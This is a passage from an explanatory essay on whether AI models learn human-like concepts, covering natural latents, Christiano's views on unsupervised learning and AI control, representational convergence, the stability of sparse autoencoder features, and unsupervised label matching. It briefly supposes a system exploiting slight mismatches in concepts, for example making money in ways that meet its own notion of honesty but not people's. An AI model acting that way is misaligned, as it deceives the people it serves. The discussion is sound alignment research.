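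This is a better reason to expect shared concepts than high mutual information is, because redundancy rules out many arbitrary variables. But a natural latent is unique only up to relabelling, which matters for whether single codes match single concepts. In the earlier example of 100 images with ten digits at ten slants, if the top and bottom halves of each image both reveal the digit and the slant, and share nothing else, then the pair (digit, slant) is a natural latent. The pair (slant, last digit of the sum) is one too, because it contains the same information. The digit alone is not, because the two halves still share the slant after you know the digit. In this case the theorem identifies what information a shared concept must contain, but doesn't separate that information into the concepts people would name.

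A different choice of parts can separate the slant from the digit. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are images of two unrelated digits by the same writer, and writers differ only in how much their handwriting slants, the images share the slant but not the digit. The slant is then a natural latent by itself. The pairing plays a similar role to the auxiliary variables in the identifiability theorems, and it is missing from a set of shuffled single digits.

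A companion post, also called *Natural Latents*, applies the theory to dogs. Two random sets of a thousand dogs give nearly the same estimate of what dogs are generally like, and the sets should be roughly independent once you know those general properties. But the example starts with animals already grouped as dogs. A learner without labels has to work out which animals belong together while learning what they have in common.

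Wentworth and Lorell do not claim to have solved the whole problem. Some pairs of variables have no natural latent, and people and machines would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Christiano's case for not relying on it

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, discussed the same hope in an essay on Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control* page. Many researchers expected that advanced systems would discover the robust concepts that people use. Someone could then state a goal directly in those concepts instead of approximating it with labels or rewards. Christiano noted that this would work only if the learned concepts were precise enough, in the right format, and close enough to human ones, and he advised researchers not to count on it.

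His first reason was that nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like, and people's assumptions about it were so vague that they were hard to examine. He thought the best available model of it was the unsupervised learning of the time, which amounted to good prediction and learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data.

He also thought work on existing methods was more productive, because researchers can understand them better and run experiments on them. This work will be especially useful if controlling AI becomes urgent soon. He expected feedback to remain important even if unsupervised learning came to dominate, since it might play a part inside unsupervised systems or be needed to get useful behaviour from the representations they learned.

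Christiano gives the example of a system that recognises scenes containing humans. If it trains on people's labels, a more capable version should get better at predicting those labels, including the mistaken ones. The hope is that an unsupervised system would discover which scenes really contain humans and be right even where the labellers were wrong. It is hard to say what would make it do that, and harder still for a concept such as "good".

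Christiano was giving advice about research, not forecasting failure. He expected large advances in unsupervised learning and thought they should make people more optimistic. He expected future systems to pick up the meaning of a new word quickly, which language models now do. His expectation about feedback has also held up well, since developers usually train a language model to predict text, then use feedback to shape its behaviour.

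Christiano and Wentworth disagree less about whether large models will have useful concepts than about how much to rely on them. Much of that disagreement is about how precisely the concepts match ours. A digit code that agrees with people 95% of the time is a good match for most purposes. It is riskier as a target, because a system that searches for the highest-scoring images may find the cases where the code and people disagree. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a more serious example. If a system's concept of honesty differs slightly from ours, and it is good at inventing ways to make money, it will probably invent some that meet its standard of honesty but not ours.

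### Do different models converge?

If the world favours certain concepts, separately trained models should come to represent it in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in design, training data and type of input. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brain recordings, treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality.

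Researchers test the hypothesis by giving two models the same inputs, or matched inputs such as a photograph and its caption. One kind of measure checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models, for example whether "dog" is closest to "wolf" and "cat" in both. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other.

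In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that similarity scores between models can rise by chance when the models are larger, or when a comparison tries many layers and combines the results. To correct the scores, they shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend for larger models to be more alike largely disappeared from CKA and other global measures, but it remained in measures based on neighbours. As models grew, they increasingly placed the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances.

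The dispute continues. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the global trend may have vanished because of how the correction treats the highest score across many layers. On this account, agreement about neighbours is well supported, but global convergence remains an open question.

Similarity between models can also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.61. Untrained models scored higher, at 0.86. Among the trained models, the similarity was concentrated in how they processed their input and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Like agreement among InfoGAN runs, this similarity may partly reflect a shared bias.

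Another reason these tests provide little evidence about single concepts is that both kinds of measure depend on distances or similarities between inputs, which stay the same when all the axes of a representation are rotated together. A model with separate codes for slant and thickness would therefore count as perfectly aligned with one whose codes are 45-degree mixtures of the two. Convergence of this kind is evidence that models hold similar information in a similar arrangement, but it could be complete even if no unit in any model matched a word.

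*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores alone do not establish what a representation is about, and suggests examining how models use their representations in tasks.

### Do the same features appear twice?

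Sparse autoencoders address the question of location more directly. They take the activations $v$ inside a trained network, which are a list of numbers computed for each input, and rewrite them as a list of features $h$ in which nearly every entry is zero. In one common design,

$$h = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ so that $\hat v$ is as close as possible to $v$.

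Unlike mutual information, sparsity favours some axes over others. Suppose a language model uses one direction for dogs and another for Paris, and few passages mention both. If the axes follow these directions, a typical passage activates at most one feature. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes either topic activate both features, so the description is less sparse.

In practice, sparsity doesn't fully determine which features an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared when they used different starting weights. An older design with a softer penalty was more consistent than TopK. Paulo and Belrose concluded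 that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make this look less discouraging. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while each unstable one mattered little. But the unstable features were not just noise, because in artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answer, several runs could find the same small group of dimensions and divide it into different features. This is the rotation problem, confined to parts of the representation.

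A feature can reappear across runs and still stand for something nobody has a word for. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most unstable features responded to rare details of wording, such as a particular form of a word. Such a feature may be easy to describe, even though it has little effect and might not appear in the next run.

Language models are also a weak test of whether concepts can arise without people's help, because their training text is already divided into words that people chose. If a feature for "dog" appears in such a model, the concept may reflect how the world is structured, or the model may have learned it because people write about dogs. Agreement between language models and models trained only on images, without labels or captions, would be more informative.

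### Which unit is which?

Even if a network has one unit for each concept, someone still has to work out which unit matches which concept, as Chen and colleagues did when they matched InfoGAN's ten code values to digits. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten values, and the information term is the same for all of them.

In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) asked whether a system could make such a match without labelled images. Their learner saw two million images of handwritten letters, in the order the letters occur in English Wikipedia, and had to identify each as one of 26 letters. The researchers scrambled the pixels the same way in every image so that the learner could not rely on knowing what images normally look like.

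The images alone were not enough. The standard clustering method k-means put only 29% of images in the right group, even when Pickett and colleagues used the labels to match groups to letters as favourably as possible. Two networks trained with knowledge of how common each letter is scored 4% to 5%, barely above the 3.8% expected from guessing. One difficulty is that some letters are equally common, such as L and H, which each make up about 3.7% of the letters in this text.

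The solution was to supply the frequencies of pairs of letters. In English, the letter after a T is an H about 14% of the time. The network guesses the letter in one image, and a fixed table of these frequencies turns that guess into a prediction for the next letter. Training rewards the network when the prediction fits its guess for the next image. Swapping L and H in the network's answers would now produce pairs that English rarely contains.

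| What the learner had | Handwritten letters | Photographs standing for letters |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of single letters (better of two methods) | 4% | 5% |
| Frequencies of letter pairs | 82% | 24% |
| Labelled images, with the same network | 82% | 33% |

For the right-hand column, Pickett and colleagues replaced each letter with a class of small colour photographs, such as apples for A. The pair frequencies were still enough to get results much better than chance.

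Most individual runs failed because they got stuck on a wrong assignment. Pickett and colleagues therefore trained 64 networks each time and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Unlike much of the selection among InfoGAN-type models, this required no labels, because a wrong assignment fits the pair frequencies less well.

People did help the learner, though not with labels. The table of letter pairs came from text in which every letter was already identified. The table recorded how the concepts relate to one another, and the learner had to find units with the same relations. Pickett and colleagues point to earlier work that similarly matched words in two languages without a dictionary, by mapping one language's representations onto the other's. If image models and text models do represent the same things as neighbours, those relations might help to identify units too.

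It is unclear how widely this method can be used. A table of pairs for a vocabulary of 30,000 words would need nearly a billion entries, and Pickett and colleagues suggest replacing it with a language model. The method also needs data in which the relations are visible. MNIST digits come in no meaningful order and are about equally common, so neither the frequency of pairs nor that of single digits could show which of InfoGAN's code values represents 3. The learner would need to know some other relation in advance, such as which digits look most alike.
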